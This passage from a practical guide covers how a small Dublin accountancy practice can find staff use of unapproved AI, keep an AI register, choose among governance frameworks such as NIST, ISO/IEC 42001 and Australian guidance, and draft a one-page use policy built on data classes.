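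Breaches that involved shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million, only about $200,000 more than the overall average of $4.44 million. The Journal of Accountancy wrongly describes the $670,000 figure as the gap between breaches caused by shadow AI and those caused by approved AI. In IBM's data, breaches that targeted the organisation's own AI averaged $4.46 million, only $170,000 less than those involving shadow AI.

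The 2026 edition of IBM's report has higher figures. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), 43% of the breached organisations had a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20%. Those breaches cost an average of $5.39 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches, so the gap had doubled to about $400,000. Each edition uses a different sample, so the rise doesn't show that the same organisations got worse. IBM's own article on the new edition, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), gives no cost for shadow AI. The $670,000 figure dates from 2025.

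These figures can't be applied to a small firm. IBM excluded very small breaches, and the smallest in the 2025 edition exposed 2,960 records. If the Dublin practice's 60 payroll clients had ten employees each, even losing all its files would be too small a breach for IBM's study. The average breach would also cost more than the practice earns in a year.

The report acknowledges other limits to its method. The sample isn't statistical, interviewees estimated the costs, and the researchers didn't control for other differences between organisations. For example, a company with a lot of shadow AI may also have poor security in general.

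A small firm can make a better estimate from its own numbers. Suppose a client's payroll leaks from the practice through a chatbot account. A partner spends 20 hours dealing with the leak at €150 an hour, a solicitor charges €2,500, and two clients leave. The average client pays €6,250 a year, which is the practice's turnover divided by its 400 clients. The first-year total is €18,000. These figures are illustrative, and the partners can replace them with their own, but €18,000 is enough to justify a search for unapproved AI use.

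### An amnesty and a search

ComplexDiscovery argues that a firm should start by finding the AI its staff already use, because a policy memo won't reveal the analyst who pastes customer records into a chatbot. It suggests checking network traffic, browser data, sign-in logs and expense claims. BizTech's *Small Businesses Must Address Shadow AI Without Slowing Innovation* (2026) recommends web filters and software that stops sensitive data from leaving the firm. Those tools need someone to run them, and they miss AI use on a phone with a mobile connection. A firm of 25 people can begin by asking staff which AI tools they use.

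Staff need some protection to answer honestly. In the Dublin practice, one partner could tell everyone that nobody will be disciplined for AI use they report by a certain date. The partners could help by describing their own use first. They may well have some to report, since 93% of executives and senior managers in the Cybernews survey used unapproved tools.

The amnesty doesn't remove the practice's duties to other people. If staff have put clients' personal data into a chatbot, the practice may have suffered a personal data breach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put the people concerned at risk. A partner should therefore be available while the answers come in.

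Upwork suggests an anonymous survey with three questions, on which tools people use, what for, and which tools they wish they had. The practice also needs to know about data and accounts:

1. Which AI tools have you used for work in the past three months, including on your own phone?
2. What did you use each one for?
3. Did you enter anything about a client, an employee or a job applicant? If so, what kind of information?
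4. Did you use a personal account or one that belongs to the practice?
5. Which task would become harder if you had to stop tomorrow?
6. Which tool do you wish you had?

Anonymity makes it easier for staff to answer honestly, although in a firm with two administrators the partners can probably guess who wrote what. If an anonymous answer mentions a client's payroll, the partners know that there may have been a breach but not whose data it was. The form can ask anyone who has put client data into an AI tool to speak to a named partner, under the same amnesty.

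The other checks find tools that people forget or don't recognise as AI. The office manager can search a year of card statements and expense claims for subscriptions. The contractor can list the outside services that staff have connected to their work accounts and the extensions in their browsers. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, cites research from March 2024 in which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft accounted for 96% of AI use at work. It makes sense to look for those three first, though the market has since changed.

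The table shows how many hours the whole search might take. These are illustrative figures for a 15-minute staff meeting, ten minutes for each questionnaire and half-hour conversations with five people.

| Step | Hours | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty and staff meeting | partner 2, everyone together 6.25 | whatever people volunteer | whatever they would rather not admit in public |
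| Questionnaire | office manager 4, everyone together 4.2 | chatbots on phones and personal accounts | features that people don't recognise as AI |
| Card statements and expenses | office manager 1.5 | paid subscriptions | free accounts |
| Sign-ins and browser extensions | contractor 3 | services connected to work accounts, extensions on work laptops | personal accounts and phones |
| Settings of existing software | office manager 3 | AI features that suppliers have added | software outside the firm's list |
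| Follow-up conversations | office manager 2.5, five staff together 2.5 | the data and the reason behind each use | people who keep quiet |
| First AI register | office manager 3, partner 1 | gaps and duplicates | anything that starts next week |

That comes to about 33 hours, including 14 for the office manager. At two hours a week, the manager would need seven weeks, so the partners would do better to free two full days. Checking expenses is quick but probably finds the least, because 70% of the employees in the global study who regularly used AI at work used free public tools.

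The contractor may offer to run the whole search as a paid audit, as Pax8 encourages IT providers to do. That could be good value for the technical checks, but an outsider is badly placed to promise staff that they won't be punished for admitting they used unapproved AI.

### Privacy limits on monitoring staff

Under the GDPR, a log of the services employees sign in to is personal data, so a firm needs a legal basis for looking at it. Consent rarely works because staff can't easily refuse their employer, so most firms would rely on their legitimate interest in protecting client data. They have to weigh that interest against employees' privacy, tell staff in advance what they will check and why, and collect no more than they need.

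The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania in a related case, *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), in which a company had dismissed an engineer after reading private messages on an account he had opened for work. It did so partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him about the monitoring or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

This suggests the practice should keep its check narrow. The contractor can report that four people have connected a transcription service without naming them or opening anything they recorded. The check should not cover personal phones or private accounts, and nobody should use the sign-in list to work out who wrote which anonymous answer. Software that continuously records what staff type is much more intrusive. A firm of 25 probably doesn't need it, and would usually have to assess the risks to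 staff in writing before using it.

### A first AI register

The results go into an AI register. Suppose the search finds three uses that the partners as a group didn't know about. A payroll clerk mentions the chatbot under the amnesty, the contractor finds a browser extension that transcribes client calls, and the card statements show that one partner pays for a chatbot. The register then has seven rows, covering these three uses, the three the partners already knew about, and the agent that nobody has switched on.

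| Use | Owner | Data involved | Risk | Decision for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant drafts messages to clients | partner A | client names and tax affairs | medium | continue, and read before sending |
| Chatbot on personal accounts summarises Revenue guidance | senior accountant | public documents | medium | continue without client data, and check against the original |
| Recruitment service ranks job applicants | office manager | CVs | high | read every CV, and ignore the ranking until the partners know the legal position |
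| Chatbot on a personal account finds payroll discrepancies | payroll clerk | salaries and personal public service numbers | high | stop today, assess the possible breach, and look for an approved tool |
| Browser extension transcribes client calls | partner B | clients' voices and finances | high | remove, and ask why people needed it |
| Paid chatbot drafts proposals for new clients | partner B | prices and prospects' names | low | continue, and move to a business account |
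| Agent in the bookkeeping package chases unpaid invoices | office manager | client balances | medium | leave switched off |

The risk ratings are the practice's own judgement and are independent of the AI Act's legal categories. Each row describes a use rather than just naming a tool, because the same chatbot can be fairly harmless when it is used with public guidance and dangerous when it is used with payroll data.

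A spreadsheet is enough for listing the AI tools staff use. The list needs a date because it starts to become outdated as soon as a supplier updates its software. The office manager could spend half an hour updating it every three months and ask about AI whenever the firm buys or renews software.

### Bans and approved alternatives

A ban appeals to small firms because it costs nothing and a partner can announce it the same day. Critics commonly object that staff will ignore it. The SANS Institute goes further and argues that a policy of denying everything by default creates shadow AI.

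The evidence for that objection is weaker than its popularity suggests. HRTechEdge reports that 28% of the workers in EisnerAmper's survey would keep using AI if their company banned it, so most did not say they would. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) cites a figure of 48% from Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees. But Teramind reportedly surveyed 300 security leaders at large companies, who have little way of knowing what their staff would do.

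Trinity's survey found that staff used public AI tools at 39% of the organisations that banned them and 93% of those that allowed them. The gap suggests that bans reduce use, but organisations with little interest in AI may find a ban easier to impose, and leaders who ban a tool may be less likely to hear that staff use it. The 39% is also only 12 of 31 organisations, so even with a perfectly random sample the true share could lie anywhere between about 24% and 56%. Trinity College Dublin's *AI expected to add €250bn to Ireland's economy by 2035* reports that an earlier edition put use despite official restrictions at 61%, up from 30% the year before, though swings of that size are probably mostly noise.

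Having no rule looks worse than having a ban for an owner who wants to know how staff use AI. Of the 24 organisations without a clear rule, 10 reported use of public tools and 11 didn't know whether staff used them.

Approved tools don't solve the problem by themselves. Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month, even as their employers supply more AI. Whether the approved tool is good enough probably matters more than whether one exists. In a survey reported in ThinkBusiness' *47% of Irish workers reassessing career paths as AI reshapes work*, 47% of workers said they would use free or public AI tools if their employer didn't provide a suitable alternative. The question was hypothetical, and Microsoft Ireland, which publicised the results, sells such alternatives.

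No study has yet followed similar firms as they adopt a ban, an approved tool or both, and asked their staff to report anonymously what they use before and after. Until then, a narrow ban combined with a good alternative seems the best option. The Dublin practice could immediately forbid staff from putting client data in personal accounts, since the harm there is serious and the rule is easy to understand. It should then find the payroll clerk an approved way to trace discrepancies before the next payroll is due.

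## Choosing a template or framework

Once a firm knows which AI its staff use, it can borrow much of what it needs to govern that use. The options range from eight lines of dos and don'ts to an international standard with 38 controls, and a firm of 25 people would have to adapt any of them. The Dublin practice would probably do best with one page of its own rules, the register it already has, and the Australian government's ten-page guidance as a checklist. A certificate makes sense only if important customers ask for one.

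### What a firm can borrow

The easiest place to start is *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), from the Australian government's National Artificial Intelligence Centre. Its six practices are to decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share information, test and monitor, and keep humans in control. These are divided into 30 steps, 13 for getting started and 17 for later. The guidance replaced a 2024 standard with ten "guardrails". Vido (2025), an employee of the accounting software company MYOB, writes in *Unlocking AI's next leap forward* that small firms could find the guardrails hard to adopt.

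The National Artificial Intelligence Centre also publishes a fuller version of about 30 pages. It comes with two documents for firms to fill in, the *AI policy guide and template* (2026) and the *AI register template* (2026). A separate screening tool, listed on the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Guidance for AI Adoption* page, helps a firm decide how much oversight each use of AI needs.

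NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary framework from the US government's standards institute. It divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: Govern (build a culture of managing risk), Map (find the risks in their context), Measure (analyse them) and Manage (decide which to act on). An unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, counts 72 subcategories under these functions. Each describes a result but not how to achieve it. In 2024 NIST added a profile of 12 risks from generative AI. Some, such as false statements and leaks of personal data, matter a great deal to an accountant, but others, such as help with chemical or nuclear weapons, do not. NIST is now revising the framework, so this is a poor time for a small firm to base its paperwork on the current version.

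ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of these documents that an outside auditor can certify a firm against. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs its AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) sells the 51-page standard for 225 Swiss francs. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the international text unchanged.

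The UK's technology department, DSIT, drafted *AI Management Essentials* (2024), a self-assessment questionnaire for small firms based on the NIST framework, the ISO standard and the EU AI Act. In February 2026, after a consultation with 65 responses, the department announced in *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) that it would not publish the finished tool. Most respondents liked the idea, but some found the language too technical, and many wanted separate routes for firms of different sizes and roles. Respondents also pointed out that firms that buy their AI often can't see the supplier's training data, so they can't answer questions about bias in it.

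ICAEW's *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025), a British accountancy body's response to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), agreed with the department that SMEs struggle to navigate AI frameworks. DSIT now plans simpler guidance for SMEs that use AI. AIME's draft questions still work as a checklist, but without the ratings and recommendations that were supposed to follow the answers.

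SafeAI-Aus' *AI Use Policy*, an open-source template for Australian businesses, is one of the shorter options. It ends with a quick guide of four dos and four don'ts. For example, staff should use only approved systems and should not paste client data into public AI tools.

| Document | Structure | Length and price | Who it assumes the firm has | What is left for the firm to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
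| NIST, framework and profile | 4 functions, 72 subcategories, 12 generative AI risks | about 50 and 60 pages, free | people who can analyse AI risks | which results matter and how to reach them |
| Bureau of Indian Standards, text of ISO/IEC 42001 | 7 clauses of requirements, 38 controls | 51 pages, CHF 225 from ISO | top management and an impartial auditor | which controls apply, with written reasons |
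| National Artificial Intelligence Centre, guidance | 6 practices, 30 steps | 10 pages, free | a senior leader, later an owner for each system | how far to take each step |
| National Artificial Intelligence Centre, policy template | 7 policy statements, 6 roles | a few pages, free | a governance committee or authority, and a compliance monitor | which data may go into which tool |
| National Artificial Intelligence Centre, register template | 12 fields for each system | a few pages, free | a register administrator | which fields are worth filling in |
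| DSIT, abandoned draft | 10 sections of multiple-choice questions | free | someone who knows the whole firm's governance | what to do about a "no" |
| SafeAI-Aus, quick guide | 4 dos, 4 don'ts | 8 lines within a longer policy, free | someone who approves tools | which tools to approve |

### Who answers for each use of AI

All the larger frameworks require a firm to decide who is responsible for its AI, but their wording differs enough that the Dublin practice would act differently depending on which one it chose.

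| Document | What it requires | What the practice would do |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Document the roles and lines of communication for AI risks, and make them clear across the organisation | Name partner A and the office manager at the top of the policy |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Top management assigns responsibility and authority for meeting the standard and for reporting on results | Record both partners' decision, and have the office manager report to them twice a year |
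| Australian guidance | A senior leader oversees all AI use; as a later step, a specific person answers for each system | Put partner A in charge, and check the owner column of the register |
| Australian policy template | Fill six roles, and name an accountable person before adopting any system | Combine the roles, and approve no tool without an owner |
| British draft | Answer yes or no: does the AI policy identify clear roles and responsibilities? | Tick "yes" once the policy does |

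The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's guidance makes assigning an owner to each system a later step, but its policy template requires an owner from the start. The template's order is better for a small firm, because naming an owner only means filling in one cell of a spreadsheet.

The ISO text, by contrast, is useful because it requires top management to assign authority along with responsibility. The practice's office manager lacks that authority. The partners could fix this by letting the office manager suspend any AI tool, including one a partner uses, until the next partners' meeting. The accompanying guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards text lists twelve areas that may need someone in charge, from security to data quality. A firm of 25 doesn't need a different person for each. The contractor could handle security and the office manager most of the rest, with partner A making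 the decisions.

Every use in the practice's first register has an owner, but one owner is the payroll clerk, who tried a chatbot on salary data. The clerk probably understands the task better than anyone else but can't buy an approved tool or accept a risk on the clients' behalf. Partner A should own that row and ask the clerk for advice.

### What happens when a firm copies a template

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre tells firms to adapt the text of the Australian policy template and match the roles to their own structure. A busy office manager could easily skip that step and just replace the placeholder with the practice's name before asking the partners to sign.

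The first problem would be the template's AI governance committee or authority, which approves high-risk systems, settles disputes about the policy and helps review it. The practice has no such body. If nobody fills the role, nobody can approve the recruitment service's ranking feature, and the office manager either stops using it or ignores the policy. If partner A fills it, partner A is probably also the policy owner and one of the approvers, so the compliance monitor reports to the same person in all three roles. The office manager is the obvious choice for compliance monitor, but would then have to audit the paperwork for a recruitment tool they own. It would be simpler to delete the committee and have partner B look at anything partner A or the office manager runs.

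Undefined and inconsistent terms cause smaller problems. The compliance monitor has to verify that staff completed the "Pre-Screening Triage", but the template doesn't use that phrase anywhere else. It presumably means the screening process described further down, but someone may waste time looking for a triage form. The policy template gives "prohibited" as an example of the worst screening result, while the register template uses "Unacceptable".

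In the 2026 version of the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's register template, the last six descriptions are next to the wrong fields. The description next to "Registered date" is for the risk level, and the one next to "Data sources and type" is for the date the firm first registered the system. The examples are still correct, so a careful reader would notice, but a template is supposed to help people who don't know what belongs in each field. The Centre's earlier *AI systems register template* (2025) has the descriptions in the right places.

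The register template also gives each system one row and one screening result, but the Australian guidance calls for separate checks on each use of a system. The practice should keep a separate row for each use and add only the template fields it lacks, such as supplier, registration date and known limitations.

Templates are also weak on law. The policy template commits the firm to Australia's AI Ethics Principles but does not mention the GDPR or the EU AI Act. The SafeAI-Aus template lists an Australian employment law, and its August 2025 copy refers to the ten-guardrail standard that the government replaced two months later. Even recent European advice can be out of date. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes the AI Act's duty on AI literacy as it stood before the Digital Omnibus changed the Act in July. DSIT refused to link its British tool to particular laws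 because they change so quickly. Leaving laws out keeps a template from going out of date, but the firm then has to find its legal duties elsewhere.

A signed template can also commit a firm to checks it won't carry out. The Australian text requires "rigorous testing" before any AI system goes into use and continuous monitoring afterwards. The practice would breach both requirements on the day it signed, because its accountants already use the email assistant, which nobody tests. If a client later complained about a mistake, the signed policy could show that the practice had failed to meet its own standard.

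The template has no rule on which data may go into which tool. A practice that handles 400 clients' tax affairs needs that rule more than any other, and the SafeAI-Aus quick guide covers much of it in one line.

### What certification demands and costs

ISO wrote its standard for organisations of any size and makes some allowance for small ones. A sole trader can count as an organisation, the amount of documentation can vary with size, and a small firm doesn't need a board separate from its managers. A firm can also leave out controls that don't apply to it. The practice develops no AI, so it could exclude the controls on design and development, but it would have to give its reasons in a statement of applicability.

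The remaining requirements are still heavy for 25 people. The practice would need to:

- define criteria for acceptable risk, and assess risks in a way that gives comparable results each time
- assess what its AI could do to individuals and to society
- set objectives for its AI and monitor them
- hold internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals
- record mistakes, their causes and the corrections.

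A firm adopting the standard would even have to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. The internal audit is probably the hardest part, because the auditor must be impartial, and an office manager who wrote and applies the rules can't credibly audit them. The standard allows the firm to pay an outside party to do it.

ISMS.online's *What Does ISO 42001 Certification Actually Cost?* estimates that a British firm with up to 50 staff usually pays £8,000 to £15,000 in total (€9,200 to €17,250 at an assumed €1.15 to the pound). This is a vendor's estimate, as ISMS.online sells certification software. For illustration, the total equals what one and a half to nearly three of the practice's average clients pay in a year.

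Part of the cost depends on how many people work with AI. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives the auditor's time under a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006. An organisation that only uses AI needs 3.5 days if up to 10 people are in scope and 4.5 days if there are 16 to 25. Someone who spends part of their time on AI counts as a fraction of a person. If each of the practice's 25 staff spent a tenth of their time on it, they would count as 2.5 people, and the audit would take 3.5 days.

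A certificate lasts three years. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditor returns every year for a check that takes a third of the original audit time. With two checks before renewal, the practice would pay for about six auditor days over the three years, or 7.5 if all its staff counted in full. The alliance also says these checks last two to five days or more, which must refer to larger organisations.

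Preparing for certification takes longer than the audit. ISMS.online's *How Long Does ISO 42001 Certification Take on Average?* estimates three to nine months from start to certificate. Companies that already have a certified information security system finish fastest. ISO's management standards share clause numbers and much of their wording, so a firm that already has one in place, which the practice does not, can reuse a lot of its paperwork.

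The certificate covers how a firm manages AI. It doesn't guarantee that a summary of tax guidance is correct or that the firm complies with EU law. In April 2026 the standard became an Irish and European one, the National Standards Authority of Ireland's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). But a firm that follows a European standard can presume it complies with an EU law only if the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal for that purpose.

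### Proposals from researchers

Some academic frameworks are explicitly for smaller organisations, so they might seem a better fit. The best known of the recent ones is probably FAIGMOE, a framework for generative AI in midsize organisations and enterprises. Weinberg (2025), in *A Framework for the Adoption and Integration of Generative AI*, divides the work into four phases: assess the organisation's readiness, plan the uses, put them into operation, and improve them.

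In the introduction, Weinberg promises "empirical validation through multiple case studies", but the paper contains none. The validation section proposes a method for future research and illustrates the framework with invented scenarios. The abstract more accurately describes the framework as conceptual and still in need of testing.

FAIGMOE is also too big for the practice. Weinberg defines midsize organisations as those with 50 to 250 employees and revenue of at least $10 million, and large enterprises as those with 1,000 or more employees, so a company with 600 staff fits neither definition. The first phase alone produces a readiness scorecard, a skills gap analysis, a risk register and recommendations. Putting a tool into operation takes a team of business leaders, technical specialists, compliance officers and change managers. The practice could reasonably take only the low-risk starting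 pilot from FAIGMOE and ignore the rest.

Koch and Wellbrock wrote their framework for small and medium-sized companies that want to use AI agents. They describe it as a synthesis of existing studies that still needs validation. Their "minimal" governance set has 14 items, including separate business and technical owners, an audit trail and a way to shut the agent down. That may be justified for an agent with access to a company's payments, but it would be far too much for an accountant who uses a chatbot to shorten an email.

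Koch and Wellbrock's most useful idea for a small firm is a one-page charter for each agent, listing its purpose, users, data, permitted and forbidden actions, human owner, measures of success and shutdown procedure. The practice could write one before it switches on the agent that chases unpaid invoices. Koch and Wellbrock also rank agents by autonomy, and recommend that an agent handle standard cases alone only after its results have proved stable. The practice's agent should therefore start by drafting reminders for the office manager to approve, and send them by itself only once those drafts have been reliable.

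In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecoms, defence and banking. From those interviews they built a "health check" with eight dimensions, each on a five-level scale. They have not yet tested whether organisations that use it do better, and it is about software engineering, mostly in large or specialised organisations.

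One hypothesis that is useful for small firms is that controls should match the authority an organisation gives its AI, because too few create risk and too many get in the way. On that view, a chatbot that only summarises public guidance needs very little paperwork, and a certified management system for it would be a mistake.

Researchers have not tested any of the three by recording what changed when small firms adopted it. They are worth reading for ideas, but a firm has no more reason to trust them than to trust the government templates.

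### Whether firms use templates, and whether it helps

Templates don't seem to reach most small firms. Vido (2026), in *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses*, reports a MYOB survey in which 85% of SMEs had no formal AI policy. The article appeared six months after the Australian government published its simplified guidance. MYOB sells software to these businesses, so it has an interest in the subject. Some of the 85% may not use AI at all, and it is unclear from the figure whether the other 15% used a government template, copied one from a website or wrote their own.

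The European surveys also report how many firms have guidelines but not where the guidelines came from. Bianchini and colleagues found that some firms want templates, though far more want money.

Evidence that templates change behaviour is weaker still. DSIT tested a prototype of its questionnaire in three pilots with industry, but it used them to improve the tool and did not report what participants did afterwards. Trinity College Dublin found that organisations with a formal policy know more about their staff's AI use, but this could equally be because policies help or because attentive managers write them.

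A trade body could compare a one-page policy with a full template fairly cheaply. It could give each to half of a few hundred volunteer firms, then ask their staff anonymously three months later what they had entered into which tools. Until someone does this, the choice depends mostly on reasoning about how small firms work.

### A certificate or a single page

The usual argument for a formal framework is that customers and insurers ask for one and tenders require it. A certificate saves customers from checking a supplier themselves, and a small supplier may have few other ways to prove that it is careful. But the demand may not exist. The British government considered requiring organisations that sold it AI products and services to complete its questionnaire. Nearly all respondents to the consultation thought this would encourage good practice, but most also acknowledged that it could harm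 competition, because small firms would find the paperwork harder. DSIT then dropped both the questionnaire and the proposed requirement. The requirement would not have applied to firms that don't sell AI, such as accountancy practices.

A better argument for the ISO standard is that its planned audits and reviews make a firm revisit its use of AI. Small firms tend to skip this kind of repeated work. The practice can get some of the same benefit without a certificate by putting two review dates in the partners' calendar.

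Staff might actually read a policy that fits on a single page. An accountant about to paste a client's figures into a chatbot will remember "no client data in personal accounts" more easily than seven policy statements about ethics and inclusion. A single page is also easier to keep up to date, but it has no room for difficult cases, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Rules for those cases belong in the register or on a separate sheet, which only the people who use the tool need to read.

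### A rule for choosing

A firm can decide by looking at its customers, its data and its uses of AI, in that order.

1. **Customers.** Look through the past year's tenders, client questionnaires and insurance renewal forms. If important customers require a certificate, and the profit from their work over three years exceeds its cost, adopt ISO/IEC 42001. If they only ask questions, a policy and a register should answer most of them.
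2. **Data.** If staff put personal or confidential data into AI tools, or might, the policy has to state which data may go into which tool, and the register has to record it. If they don't, the eight lines of the SafeAI-Aus quick guide may be enough.
3. **Uses.** If AI influences a decision about a person, or acts before anyone has checked its work, write a separate sheet for that use.

If none of the Dublin practice's clients has asked about certification, which is plausible because most are sole traders and small companies, the practice can rule out the ISO standard for now. Its data is sensitive, so the one-page policy needs a firm rule about client information. The recruitment ranking needs its own sheet, as does the invoice agent if the partners ever switch it on.

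The Australian guidance is a good source of questions for the recruitment sheet. One is which applicants the ranking could treat unfairly. Another is how a rejected applicant can question the result and who can turn the ranking off, which the office manager can probably answer straight away. A third is what proof the supplier can show that it tested the feature, and the office manager will have to write to the supplier about that. If the supplier can't show any testing, the practice has a good reason to keep ignoring the ranking.

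For example, the office manager might take one hour to read the ten-page guidance, three to draft the policy, one to tidy the register and two to write the recruitment sheet. Partner A might take one hour to read the guidance and two to review the drafts. The total is ten hours, seven of them the office manager's. With the 14 hours already spent searching for unapproved AI, the office manager would have used 21 of the 92 hours available in the year.

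The practice should apply the rule again if its circumstances change. If it bid for the payroll work of a hospital or a bank, for example, the customer might send a long security questionnaire with a page about AI. Before paying for an audit, the partners could ask whether the customer would accept a policy and register.

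## Writing the use policy

A use policy is a firm's written rules on which AI tools staff may use, with which data, for which work and with what checks. The Dublin practice can fit its policy on one page if the partners write rules about data rather than products. They have to decide who owns the policy, what it covers, which data may go into which tools, which uses need permission, who checks the output, when to tell clients, how staff report mistakes and when to review the policy. Evidence on whether written policies change what staff do is mixed, partly, it seems, because people misread vague rules or never see them.

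### How small firms make their rules

Researchers have rarely observed a small firm writing an AI policy. *Incorporating Artificial Intelligence in Small Businesses*, a literature review, reports that there is little guidance suited to these firms. The closest studies are about how small firms adopt AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2026) describes owner-managers as central to technology decisions and argues that a small firm's controls, formal or informal, should suit the firm.

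Many rules for using AI are never written down. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026). Staff had mostly started using AI informally, and had developed habits for deciding when a draft was fit to send to a client. They checked it against the standards of their trade, looked for real sources when the AI's references failed, and did some work without AI. The interviews date from 2023, when models were much weaker, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools. But these habits may still be relevant, because the person who uses AI in a small business often has to answer to the client.

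Large organisations also write rules after their staff have started using generative AI. A manager at a government ministry told Bosch and colleagues that 94% of its staff used generative AI daily while the ministry was still writing its policies.

Clients also influence a firm's AI rules. Amanollahnejad, Fosso-Wamba and colleagues, in *Aligning Socio-Technical Systems*, list client expectations among the outside pressures on SMEs that adopt AI. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, studied freelancers, who are in effect one-person firms, and the clients who hire them. When their current client gave no clear rules, many freelancers followed an earlier employer's, which often didn't fit the new work. A small firm that copied a large client's AI policy could also end up with rules that don't fit its work.

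Staff can help write the rules. *Bridging the Gap*, an interview study of SMEs, recommends light "umbrella guardrails" for legal and ethical risks and a workplace where people can describe how they use AI without fear of criticism. Too many rules stop people experimenting, but without enough of them, what individuals learn doesn't spread through the firm. The RAISE project's *Key Recommendations for Improving SME Use of Generative AI* (2024), which draws on 23 interviews at nine companies, reports that SMEs want guidance they can build into their own rules.

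In the Dublin practice, the partners could decide the rules and then ask a payroll clerk, an accountant and a trainee to spend 15 minutes each looking for problems in the draft, because those three know which rule would make a routine task impossible.

### Who owns the policy and what it covers

Partner A should own the policy, rather than the office manager or the IT contractor, because only a partner can make everybody follow it. The office manager should run it day to day. Both partners should sign it, so that neither can treat it as the other's project. The Law Society of Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Policy*, a template for small and medium-sized law firms, has fields on its cover for the version, adoption date, approver, owner and next review date. These are worth copying because they let staff check whether they have the current version.

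A use policy is clearer if it lists what the software does, such as writing, summarising, transcribing, ranking or acting on someone's behalf. The word "chatbots" is easy to understand but leaves out the email assistant and the feature that ranks job applicants, while "artificial intelligence" would include the spam filter. The policy should also cover personal phones when staff use them for work, because the contractor can't see those devices.

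CPAI's *Drafting an AI Policy that Actually Works*, written for American accountancy firms, advises them to state what they are governing and why, and to link the reason to professional duties. Two accountancy bodies, one of them the ACCA, wrote CCAB-I's *Pointers for a firm's Artificial Intelligence policy* (2025) for Irish accountants. The insurance broker Lockton, in *Accountants*, reminds ACCA-regulated firms that the five principles in the ACCA's code of ethics still apply when they use AI. The Law Society of Ireland's *Guidelines for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by the Legal Profession* (2025) also link solicitors' use of AI to a professional code.

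Linking the policy to accountants' existing duty of confidentiality saves a lot of explaining. Accountants already know that they can't show a client's file to a stranger, so the policy only has to make clear that the same rule applies to a chatbot on a personal account. Payroll clerks and administrators may not belong to a professional body, so the policy has to spell out the duty for them.

### A list of tools or a rule about data

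A use policy usually either lists approved tools or sets a rule based on the data and the use. With a list, staff don't have to judge anything, the contractor can block any tool not on it, and a partner can easily tell whether someone broke the policy.

Lists of approved tools become outdated quickly. Suppliers add features to a tool after a firm has approved it, change their terms, and sell consumer and business accounts under the same name. New tools also appear faster than a part-time approver can assess them. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2025), which reports what product managers thought of a prototype AI tool, notes that companies' approval processes may become outdated, and that some of the managers put redacted information into ordinary chatbots. A list of tools also doesn't cover which data employees may enter, so an accountant who sees a chatbot on it could reasonably assume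 that payroll files are allowed.

A rule such as "no client data in an account the practice doesn't manage" also covers tools that don't exist yet. But staff have to apply it themselves, and they know little about what suppliers do with data. In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) asked 224 Europeans who used ChatGPT at work to judge whether 11 statements about how it handled data were true or false. On average, participants got 36% right. The researchers report that 90% wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymise personal information, though that figure may include people who answered "unsure", which counted as wrong.

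Staff are badly placed to judge whether a tool is safe, but they can usually tell whether a document is about a client. The practice would do best to put a rule about data in the policy and a short list of tools in the AI register. The office manager can then update the list every three months without asking everyone to read a new policy.

### Three kinds of data and three kinds of use

The practice needs only three classes of data:

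- Public information is anything already published, such as Revenue guidance, legislation and the practice's own adverts.
- Internal information is about the practice's own business, such as prices, procedures and the names of prospective clients.
- Confidential information is about an identifiable client, employee or job applicant.

The rule also depends on the use, because a mistake in a colleague's notes does less harm than one in a tax return. The table gives the rule for each combination, with an example.

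| | Output stays in the practice | Output goes to a client or another outsider | AI ranks people or acts before anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Any tool (summarise Revenue guidance) | Any tool, once the sender has checked the output (write a newsletter about the Budget) | Ask partner A (post tax news on the website automatically) |
| **Internal** | Tools on the register (rewrite the holiday procedure) | Tools on the register, once the sender has checked the output (draft a proposal) | Ask partner A (let an agent order stationery) |
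| **Confidential** | Tools marked "client data" on the register (find a payroll discrepancy) | Tools marked "client data", once the sender has checked the output (draft an email about a tax bill) | No, unless partner A has signed a sheet for that use (rank job applicants, chase unpaid invoices) |

At first only the email assistant would have the "client data" mark, and only if partner A is satisfied with the supplier's contract. The payroll clerk therefore can't use AI to look for discrepancies until the practice has bought a suitable tool.

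Redacted information is the hardest to classify. In a survey by Nirschl and colleagues, 47 of the 103 people whose employer had a policy said it involved anonymising what they entered, making this the most commonly reported rule. But deleting a name is often not enough. People in Leitrim could still identify "a dentist in a small Leitrim village who is selling a racehorse". If somebody could still recognise the client, the information is confidential.

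### Which uses need permission

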